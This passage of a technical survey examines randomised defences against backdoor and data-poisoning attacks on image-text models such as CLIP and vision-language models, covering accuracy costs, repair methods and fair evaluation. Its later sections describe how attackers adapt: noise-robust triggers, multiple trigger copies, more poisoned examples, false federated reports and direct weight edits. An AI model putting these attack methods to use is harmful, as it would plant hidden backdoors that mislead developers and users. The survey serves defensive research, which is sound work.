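A majority vote over answers would be much harder to certify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same 25% noise, replacing one token could multiply the losing answer's share of the votes by about 150,000. Ruling out a changed majority with 99% confidence would take about 1.4 million unanimous runs. If the noise redrew 60% of the tokens, a 90% majority would be enough to certify the answer against one replaced token, but few questions would still make sense.

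Both multimodal methods treat the trained model as fixed, and their proofs hold whatever that model has learned, so they could still help if it has a backdoor. If the trigger is within the certified size, the smoothed model must give the same answer with and without it, and backdoored models usually answer clean inputs correctly. However, the methods cannot guarantee that poisoning didn't change the model's answers to clean inputs.

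The partition theorem applies to any inference noise with a known profile, which suggests a way to add that guarantee. A defender could split the training data, train a separate image-text model on each part, and then apply the noise of Delattre and colleagues to each test input. No known study has tested this combination.

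## How much accuracy does randomisation cost?

The accuracy lost by randomising labels depends on the strength of the noise and the number of examples in each class. With ten classes, mild noise requires slightly more data and strong noise dozens of times as much. When images and questions are perturbed, the loss of accuracy depends more on the kind of change than on how damaged the input looks to a person.

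### How much more data noisy labels need

Randomised response shrinks the gap between any two labels' frequencies by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

A defender can estimate the original gap by dividing the observed gap by $\lambda$, but this also multiplies the sampling error by $1/\lambda$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so restoring the original precision takes roughly $1/\lambda^2$ times as many examples.

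Suppose 10% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are "cat". A sample of 900 true labels estimates this share with a standard error of one percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the same precision takes about 5,900 noisy labels. The next table gives the calculation for other noise levels.

| $\varepsilon$, ten classes | $\lambda$ | Data needed for the same precision | What 50,000 noisy labels are worth |
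|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.4 times as much | 35,500 true labels |
| 2 | 0.39 | 6.6 times | 7,600 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47 times | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 270 times | 190 |

The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of labels. With 3,000 possible answers as the labels, $\varepsilon = 2$ would require about 220,000 times as much data, and even $\varepsilon = 7.8$ would require five times as much.

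These figures give a rough sense of scale but do not predict a neural network's accuracy. A classifier only has to rank the right label first, which takes less data than estimating that label's exact frequency, and a network with good image features can combine evidence from similar images. In CIFAR-10 tests by Razmi and colleagues, ALIBI lost less than two points of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2$, but LP-2ST lost more than eleven at $\varepsilon = 0.9$.

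### Why rare classes lose more

The inverse-square rule is exact for a label that makes up $1/K$ of the data. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 2$, estimating a label's frequency takes about five times as many examples as it would without randomisation if the label makes up half the data, and about 40 times as many if it makes up 1%.

Random replacements can far outnumber the correct uses of a rare label. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images, one class has 100 images and each of the other nine has 1,100. After randomised response at $\varepsilon = 2$, about 45 images from the rare class keep their label, and about 604 images from other classes acquire it by chance. Only 7% of the images with the rare label then belong to that class, compared with 48% for a common label.

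Noise strong enough to hide 100 poisoned examples may also hide a genuine class with 100 examples, which limits the defence as well as the model's accuracy. The shortlists of Ghazi and colleagues don't necessarily help, because if a shortlist leaves out a rare but correct answer, the method will always replace that answer.

### Private training of CLIP

The best available figures for an image-text model come from *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*. Its method, DP-CLIP, adapts DP-SGD, so it adds noise to gradients instead of labels. It clips the gradient of the whole batch at once because CLIP's loss compares all the pairs in the batch. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on image datasets, using captions built from the class names. They measured accuracy but did not report a backdoor test in their main experiments.

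| $\varepsilon$ | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.07% | 93.81% | not reported | not reported |
| 10 | 95.48% | 92.53% | 79.64% | 92.47% |
| 3 | 95.16% | 91.56% | 78.22% | 91.31% |
| 1 | 94.74% | 90.31% | 76.29% | 88.59% |
| 0.5 | 94.03% | 88.92% | 74.62% | 84.95% |
| 0.25 | 93.19% | 87.18% | 71.55% | 77.55% |
| Before fine-tuning | 88.31% | 24.86% | 62.36% | 27.59% |

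As $\varepsilon$ decreased from 10 to 0.25, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 points on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes. The larger drop on CIFAR-100 fits the argument about rare classes, though CIFAR-100 is also a harder task. Accuracy on traffic signs fell by 14.9 points, which suggests that noise reduces accuracy more when the model's pretraining covered little of the subject.

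Training on more data offset much of the accuracy lost to noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the model classified 38.0% of traffic signs correctly after training on a tenth of the data, and 79.4% after training on half. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it classified 28.3% correctly after training on a tenth, barely better than with no fine-tuning.

The same paper reports results for BLIP, a captioning model, fine-tuned on photographs taken by blind people. Fine-tuning raised its CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) from 43.1 to 69.5 without privacy protection, to 69.0 at $\varepsilon = 5$, but only to 58.4 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Classification accuracy can therefore understate how much the noise degrades written output.

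These losses don't indicate how much accuracy randomised response would lose at the same $\varepsilon$. They come from adding noise after combining many examples, with an $\varepsilon$ that protects a whole image-caption pair. Combining first gives much smaller errors. Suppose a defender wants to count the "cat" labels in a set of 10,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the true count is 1,000. Adding Laplace noise to the finished count gives a typical error of 1.4. Randomising each label separately, with ten classes, gives a typical error of about 200. If the defender uses only the count, the privacy guarantee limits an attacker who alters labels equally in both cases. Randomised response has a larger error because it produces a complete set of noisy labels that any training method can use.

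### Which details does noise destroy?

Perturbing an image should reduce accuracy most when the answer depends on a small detail, such as a digit on a receipt or the number of people in a crowd. Tests on recent models partly support this, but the models tolerate pixel noise better than blurring or stretching.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 49 ways of degrading the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMBench, the set that depends more on the pictures, heavy shot noise (random variation like that in a photograph taken in poor light) lowered accuracy by 5.1 points for the Qwen models and 12.9 for Gemma. Severe upsampling, a resizing operation, lowered it by between 26 and 34 points. Even light glass blur, which moves nearby pixels around, lowered it by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the arrangement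 of small patches, which distortion disturbs but noise does not.

Turning an image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered accuracy by 6.9. RoCLIP and RobustIT flip images during training, which may make a model less sensitive to flips. But mirroring swaps left and right, so the picture no longer matches the recorded answer to a question like "What is to the left of the kettle?"

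The choice of test also affects the apparent cost. Removing the image altogether lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, the other set. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the benefit of having an image:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on distorted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy without images}}.$$

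If a model scores 40% with images and 30% without them, noise that lowers its score with images to 35% has removed half the benefit of the images. A defender who looked only at the five-point drop would underestimate the damage.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared 18 distortions on reading tasks, adjusting each to several matched levels of visible damage. Across six models and 100 questions, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy by an average of 11.9% relative to the original, which would lower a score of 60% to about 53%. Isolated black and white pixels reduced accuracy by 14.0%, glass blur by 44.5% and pixelation by 46.1%.

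The main test used blur, warping, colour shifts and artificial snow, but not pixel noise. Under the worst condition for each model, models kept an average of 82.6% of their accuracy on documents, receipts and similar images, but only 67.6% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Models that scored well on clean images could still lose much of their accuracy. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fell from 78.2% on clean images to about 49% under its worst condition, while Gemini-3-Flash fell from 71.5% to about 62%.

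Altering the text can change the question. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), which tests questions about attributes, counts and existence, warns that dropping words can delete the name of the thing the question is about, so the original answer may no longer apply. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) deletes 10% to 70% of the attribute, relation or count words from captions, then tests whether a model can still find the matching image. A caption that loses "three" from "three dogs on a beach" also fits pictures with two dogs or five.

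No known study measures how random word deletion affects negation in these models, but deleting a "not" can reverse a question's meaning. If a defender deletes each word with probability 10%, "Which of these is not a fruit?" loses its "not" a tenth of the time. At inference, a vote over several randomly altered copies of the question would usually recover the right answer. In training, about a tenth of such questions would lose their "not" but keep their original answer, so the model would be trained on wrong answers.

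Even changes that preserve the meaning of an input can lower accuracy. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that a substantial share of answers changed under at least one small shift, rescaling or rewording. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after shifts of a few pixels. This test is stricter than average accuracy because one failure among many variants counts, but unstable answers still make it harder for the answer the model would give without the backdoor to win a vote.

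Mild noise therefore causes only a small, acceptable loss of accuracy on many tasks, but it is useful only if it also disables the trigger. In one captioning test described earlier, the spatial transformation that stopped most attacks with an invisible trigger also cut the CIDEr score by 45%.

### Computing cost

Drawing random labels takes almost no computation. But if the defender compensates by collecting 6.6 times as much data, training for the same number of passes takes about 6.6 times as long. Defences that repeatedly train or run models multiply the computation directly. The last row of this table is an illustrative case, and the others use settings from earlier sections.

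| Defence | Extra training | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels, drawn once | None, for the same amount of data | 1 |
| Trap on Text | None | 2 |
| SmoothGuard | None | 10 |
| RAB on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 1,000 models instead of one | 1,000 |
| 100 data partitions, 100 noisy copies of each input | 100 models, each trained on 1% of the data | 10,000 |

If one run takes half a second, ten runs take five seconds of computing time and 10,000 take about 83 minutes. Extra processors shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computing time.

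Partitioning the data adds little to the total training time because each model learns from a small part, but every answer then requires running many models. Training repeatedly on full copies of the data takes much longer. In one of Xun and colleagues' Otter tests, an undefended training run took 1,206 seconds, so 1,000 runs would take about two weeks on the same equipment. RAB avoided this problem on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using very small training sets.

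### Repairing CLIP without input noise

Two recent repair methods remove backdoors from CLIP at a modest cost in ordinary accuracy, without noisy labels or a vote over noisy inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, leave CLIP's own weights unchanged and add trainable vectors to the later layers of its image encoder. These make up 0.27% of the model's parameters. The method, RVPT, minimises

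$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\overline{\cos}(c, \sigma),$$

where $\overline{\cos}(c,\sigma)$ is the average similarity between the new image features $c$ and the backdoored model's features $\sigma$. The second term pushes the new features away from the old ones, and the first preserves those that help to classify clean images. Features that respond only to the trigger do nothing for the first term, so the model tends to lose them.

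The paper's headline result is that the success rate of BadCLIP, the optimised patch of Liang and colleagues, fell from 89.70% to 2.76%. The 89.70% is the rate after CleanCLIP; with no defence it was 99.83%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 62.01% before poisoning, 61.33% for the backdoored model and 61.81% after RVPT. RVPT used 16 clean, labelled images for each of the 1,000 classes and took 45 minutes, while CleanCLIP used 250,000 image-caption pairs and took nearly four hours.

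Most of RVPT's accuracy loss occurs on other kinds of image. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers often misclassify, accuracy fell from 30.80% to 16.84%. On artworks and other renditions, it fell from 65.49% to 57.37%. When Zhang and colleagues used a repaired encoder in LLaVA, attack success in captioning fell from 95.12% to 0%, but BLEU, a measure of similarity to human captions, also fell from 6.22 to 4.51.

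*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first identifies the attacker's target by searching for one small change that makes the model misclassify many images, and seeing which class gains the most predictions. It then reconstructs a working trigger for that class and retrains the neurons that respond to it most strongly. This takes about two hours on one graphics processor. The table compares the two methods against BadCLIP on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 are image encoder designs.

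| Method and encoder | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVPT, ViT-B/32 | 99.83% to 2.76% | 61.33% to 61.81% | 16,000 labelled images |
| InverTune, ResNet-50 | 98.36% to 0.49% | 58.32% to 55.25% | 50,000 images, and a batch of 64 for the final step |
| InverTune, ViT-B/32 | 99.23% to 0.17% | 60.97% to 54.83% | The same |

RVPT has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on labelled ImageNet images and the test uses the same classes. InverTune depends on finding the right target. When it was deliberately given an unrelated class, the attack still succeeded 78.88% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, InverTune could not identify the target, but the backdoor worked only 1.30% of the time anyway.

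InverTune lowered a clean CLIP model's accuracy from 59.69% to about 59.1%. Randomising training labels lowers accuracy whether or not anyone has poisoned the data but, unlike both repair methods, it doesn't need a clean dataset.

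## How do attackers adapt to a defence that adds randomness?

An attacker who knows how a defence generates its noise can choose a trigger that works on average, even without knowing which random values the defence will draw. Attackers can also repeat the trigger, add more poisoned examples, or send false reports that look like noisy honest ones.

### Knowing the noise but not the draw

A randomised defence consists of a rule, such as "keep each label with probability 45%", and a random draw that determines which labels are kept. The rule is hard to hide, because researchers publish their methods and most defences use a few familiar kinds of noise. The draw can and should stay secret, because an attacker who could predict the training program's random seed might work out in advance which labels would be kept.

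Ma and colleagues made the same assumption about their attacker. Let $T_\eta$ be the change that the defence makes when it draws $\eta$. The attacker then looks for the trigger $\Theta$ with the highest average success,

$$\max_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[\Pr\big(f(T_\eta(x \oplus \Theta,\, q)) = o^*\big)\Big].$$

Suppose one patch works 95% of the time on unaltered images and 20% of the time on noisy ones, while another works 85% of the time on unaltered images and 70% on noisy ones. An attacker who knows the defence adds noise picks the second patch. (The figures in this section's worked examples are illustrative.)

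An attacker can overcome a majority vote by making the trigger slightly more resistant to noise. If a trigger has a 45% chance of surviving in each noisy copy, and all the other copies agree on the right answer, the attacker's target output wins a vote over 101 copies about 16% of the time. If the chance of survival rises to 55%, the target output wins about 84% of the time.

| Attacker's response | Defences it weakens | Cost to the attacker |
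|---|---|---|
| A trigger that survives random changes | Noise and voting at inference, random changes to training images | An unusually stable trigger may be easier to detect |
| Several copies of the trigger | Masking, cropping, deleting words | More changes to each input |
| More poisoned examples | Randomised labels and captions | More material to plant, and more for a filter to find |
| False reports that resemble noise | Noise that participants add themselves | Control of several participants |

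Several copies of a trigger help the attacker because only one has to survive. If each copy independently survives 30% of the time, at least one of two survives 51% of the time and at least one of three survives 66% of the time. The gain is smaller when the noise covers the whole image, since the copies then tend to survive or fail together. Two or three patches also barely helped against PurMM, which uses attention to look for triggers instead of searching at random.

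An attacker's simplest response to randomised labels is to add more poisoned examples. In the earlier example with ten labels and $\varepsilon = 2$, 100 mislabelled images gave the target a clear lead. If the defender strengthens the noise to $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker needs about 580 images for an equally clear lead, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ about 2,800. In a training set of 50,000, the poisoned share rises from 0.2% to 5.6%. An attacker who can post images on the open web may be able to add that many. The stronger noise also removes information from the defender's honest labels at a similar rate.

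### Nineteen defences and one attack

*BadCLIP++*, published in February 2026, claims that its attack resists defences. The attack alters 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, or 0.3%. It pastes a small pattern resembling a QR code at a random position in each of these images and inserts a phrase about bananas into the original caption, so the caption still partly fits the picture. Without a defence, the resulting CLIP model classified 99.99% of ImageNet photographs containing the pattern as bananas. Its accuracy on photographs without the pattern was 58.92%, compared with 59.69% for the original model.

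The paper's tables give an attack success rate for only eight of the nineteen defences, and the rate exceeds 99.90% for four of those eight. The tables therefore do not support the abstract's claim that attack success stays above 99.90% under all nineteen.

| Defence | Attack success, ordinary patch | Attack success, BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | 64.52% | 99.99% | 54.12% |
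| TSC | 93.89% | 99.99% | 55.51% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13% | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| ABL | 96.56% | 99.91% | 45.62% |
| UBT | 0.00% | 98.67% | 57.20% |
| RoCLIP | 91.06% | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77% | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.11% | 0.37% | 15.21% |

SafeCLIP stopped the attack but left the model with only 20.94% accuracy on clean data. The other eleven defences are detectors, which flag suspicious training examples, models or inputs but do not repair the model.

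Six of the nineteen clearly rely on random or graded perturbation, though none uses strict randomised response:

- RoCLIP matches images with captions from a changing pool.
- CleanerCLIP trains on new combinations of randomly chosen clean examples.
- PSBD randomly switches off parts of the network and alters the image's colours.
- STRIP blends each input with 64 other images.
- SCALE-UP and TeCo apply distortions such as blur and noise at increasing strengths.

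CleanCLIP, which trains on altered copies of clean pairs, could count as a seventh. The paper tests a strong attack against these standard defences. It describes fixed settings for them, including a threshold of 0.3 for STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo, and reports no retuning against the new attack. The attackers also did not optimise their trigger against any particular defence's noise.

RoCLIP's poor result is weak evidence that the new attack is harder to remove, because an ordinary patch also succeeded against RoCLIP 91.06% of the time. RoCLIP had stopped a patch completely in its developers' tests, but they trained CLIP from scratch, whereas this test used an already trained model and a poisoning rate 20 times as high. CleanerCLIP's result is better evidence, because CleanerCLIP had cut the success rate of the attack's predecessor, BadCLIP, to 1.61%.

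The trigger withstands noise. In a separate test, the researchers used it as a hidden watermark and tried to recognise triggered images by their embeddings, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, they recognised 90.31% of the images, and 86.23% after changes such as added noise, compression and cropping. At 1%, the figures were 99.95% and 99.93%, so more poisoning made the trigger both more effective and more robust. Printed on stickers and photographed on real objects, the trigger worked 65.03% of the time, compared with 17.86% for an ordinary patch and 0% for BadCLIP.

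### Stability can give a trigger away

The same stability may have shown up in the scores of two of the detectors, but as a sign that the poisoned examples were clean. PSBD measures how far a model's predictions move under random changes and flags the more sensitive half of the data. It caught only 0.3% of the poisoned examples in *BadCLIP++*, where random flagging would have caught about half, and it wrongly flagged 50.4% of the clean ones. Almost every poisoned example must therefore have been more stable than a typical clean one.

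A defender who discarded the stable half instead would have removed 99.7% of the 1,500 poisoned pairs, leaving four or five, but would also have lost about half the clean data. But the same approach would have missed 94.2% of the examples with an ordinary patch. The defender would have to know which kind of trigger to expect, or look for both unusually stable and unusually unstable behaviour.

STRIP's score is further evidence of this. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. With triggers in 30% of the inputs, guessing scores about 30%, and a detector that ranks every clean image as more suspicious than every triggered one scores about 17%. STRIP scored 19.85%, so it did distinguish triggered images from clean ones, but it mostly ranked the clean ones as more suspicious. According to the table's caption, lower scores mean better detection, which would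 make this attack easier to detect than the five others in the table. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the attack reduced the detectors to near-random performance. SCALE-UP and TeCo, at 28.26% and 29.67%, were close to guessing.

An attacker can also use randomness to make a trigger behave less suspiciously. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined three faint changes to an image: a slight warp, a little noise and some sharpening. They tested this only on image classifiers. On two of their three datasets, they also trained the model on correctly labelled images with randomised versions of each change. This teaches the model to ignore changes that only resemble the trigger, but it does not train the trigger to survive noise.

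The randomised examples were meant to evade detectors such as TeCo, which flags an image if the strength of distortion needed to change the model's prediction varies widely between kinds of distortion. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they reduced TeCo's AUC from 0.99 to 0.61, though the paper's main comparison gives 0.40 for the same dataset. On photographs of faces, the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.46. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.16 on CIFAR-10 as a success for the attack, but a defender who reversed TeCo's rule would get 0.84.

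With all three changes present, the attack succeeded at least 99.77% of the time on every dataset. Requiring all three should make the trigger more vulnerable to noise, because destroying any one of them would disable it. If each change independently survived 60% of the time, all three would survive 22% of the time, whereas a trigger that needed only one of the three would work 94% of the time. Vu and colleagues made each change stronger than it needed to be on unaltered images, to leave a margin for distortion, but they did not test a vote over noisy copies. BTI-DBF, a defence that reconstructs the trigger, reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1.79%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.72% to 79.35%.

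A defender who runs both TeCo and another detector, MSPC, leaves the attacker a narrower range of triggers. Strong triggers that resist every kind of distortion evade TeCo more easily, but they can expose the attacker to MSPC, which looks for predictions that stay too constant when an image's pixel values are scaled up. Against the three-part trigger, however, MSPC's AUC was only between 0.48 and 0.68.

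### Lies that pass for noise

In federated learning, participants can use local differential privacy, adding noise to their reports before sending them to the server, much as Warner's respondents used the spinner themselves. This gives a dishonest participant an advantage, because honest reports can also look strange and the server has to correct for the noise in them.

The coin-toss survey shows how the correction magnifies lies. Of the 1,000 people asked about cheating on their taxes, 35% said "yes", and the researcher corrected this to the true figure of 20%. If 50 people who have never cheated ignore the coins and say "yes", the share of "yes" answers rises to about 38.75%, since about 12 of them would have said "yes" anyway. The same correction then gives 27.5%. In a survey without coins, the same 50 lies would have produced an estimate of 25%.

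One federated method, LDP-FL, applies a similar rule to a model's weights. For a weight $w$ between $c - r$ and $c + r$, a participant sends one of two values,

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

and picks the higher one with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{w-c}{2r}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

When a weight $w$ is at either end of its range, $c \pm r$, this is randomised response with two labels. The average report equals $w$ only because the two values a participant can send lie outside the range. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$ they are $c \pm 2.79r$. An attacker can always send the higher value, which an honest participant could also have sent. If 2 of 20 participants do this for a weight whose honest value is $c$, they move the average by $0.28r$ at $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and by $0.12r$ at $\varepsilon = 2.5$. Without the noise, they could move it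 by at most $0.1r$ while staying within the range.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, attacked three federated learning methods that use local differential privacy, testing them on image classifiers. The attackers tried to ruin the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. When they controlled 2 of the 20 participants, the error rate of one method, LDP-FL, on handwritten digits rose from 11% to between 64% and 89%, depending on the attack, compared with about 90% for random guessing.

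The server can try to discard reports that differ too much from the rest, so Wang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks that keep false reports close to honest ones. The attacker could see what the honest participants sent. Against two methods that add noise to gradients, an attacker controlling 15% of the participants raised the error rate above 60%, even when the server used one such filter, Multi-Krum. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was harder to attack on the two simpler datasets, where the attacker needed to control 20% to 25% of the participants to have a significant effect.

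Stronger noise helped the attackers. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, controlling 5% to 10% of the participants was enough for a highly effective attack on the two gradient methods, even with filtering. This may be partly because the noise itself leaves training close to failure. LDP-FL remained stable without an attack at $\varepsilon = 0.674$ but failed at 0.673, with an error rate of about 88.7%.

This is another reason for a defender to collect labels first and randomise them afterwards. If the researcher in the survey tossed the coins for everyone, the 50 liars could raise the estimate only to 25%, the same as they could without noise. The attacker could still add more false labels.

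Attackers can also write backdoors directly into a model's weights, as *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed for vision-language models. This bypasses defences that act on training data.

### How a defender can respond

Certificates hold even if the attacker knows the noise distribution, so designing a better trigger within the stated size doesn't help the attacker. The attacker has to use a larger trigger or more poisoned examples, which is easy when the certificate covers only a fraction of one pixel.

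If a defence hid the same random blocks of every image, an attacker could find out which parts remained visible and put the trigger there. Drawing fresh noise for each query prevents this simpler adaptation, so the attacker has to find a trigger that works across many draws.

Fresh noise also gives the attacker another chance with every attempt. A trigger that survives 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This matters when one success is enough, such as getting a banned image past a filter. A vote over 101 independently perturbed copies of each input would reduce the chance of any success in ten attempts to roughly 0.01%, provided the other copies agree on the right answer. The defender can also limit repeated submissions of similar images.

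A defender can inspect a model for backdoors in its weights. Dabholkar and colleagues gave a language-model agent access to the weights alone, and it flagged every backdoored model they tested and none of the clean ones. They did not report testing it against an attacker who tried to hide the edits.

### What a fair adaptive test needs

A fair test of a randomised multimodal defence would give the attacker the defence's code and noise distribution, but not its random draws. The attacker should optimise the trigger against the average result over many draws. Reusing a trigger designed for an undefended model, as most experiments on randomised defences do, can make a weak defence look strong. Sabolić and colleagues tested BYORn against adaptive attacks, but it does not rely mainly on noise.

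The test should cover backdoors triggered by the image, by the text, by either one, and only by both together. It should report separate success rates for inputs with only the image trigger, only the text trigger, both, and neither. It should also include altered images that activate text backdoors.

Testing a defence at one poisoning rate is not enough, because label noise may stop 100 poisoned examples and fail against 600. Evaluators should report the rate at which the defence starts to fail, along with its clean accuracy at that noise setting. They should also state whether the attacker controls only some of the data or the whole training process. In *BadCLIP++*, the data-only version of the attack succeeded 81.13% of the time after CleanCLIP, compared with 99.98% when the attacker also controlled training.

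Researchers should run each triggered input through the defence many times, because an average success rate does not show whether a vote across runs would help. This would also show how often an attacker succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

Evaluators should also let the defender adapt, by choosing new thresholds and checking whether a detector's score separates triggered inputs from clean ones in the opposite direction. They should then give the attacker another turn against the revised defence. They should also run the same defence with its randomness switched off. PATE stopped a backdoor without any noise, so without this comparison evaluators could credit randomness with protection that comes from another part of the method.
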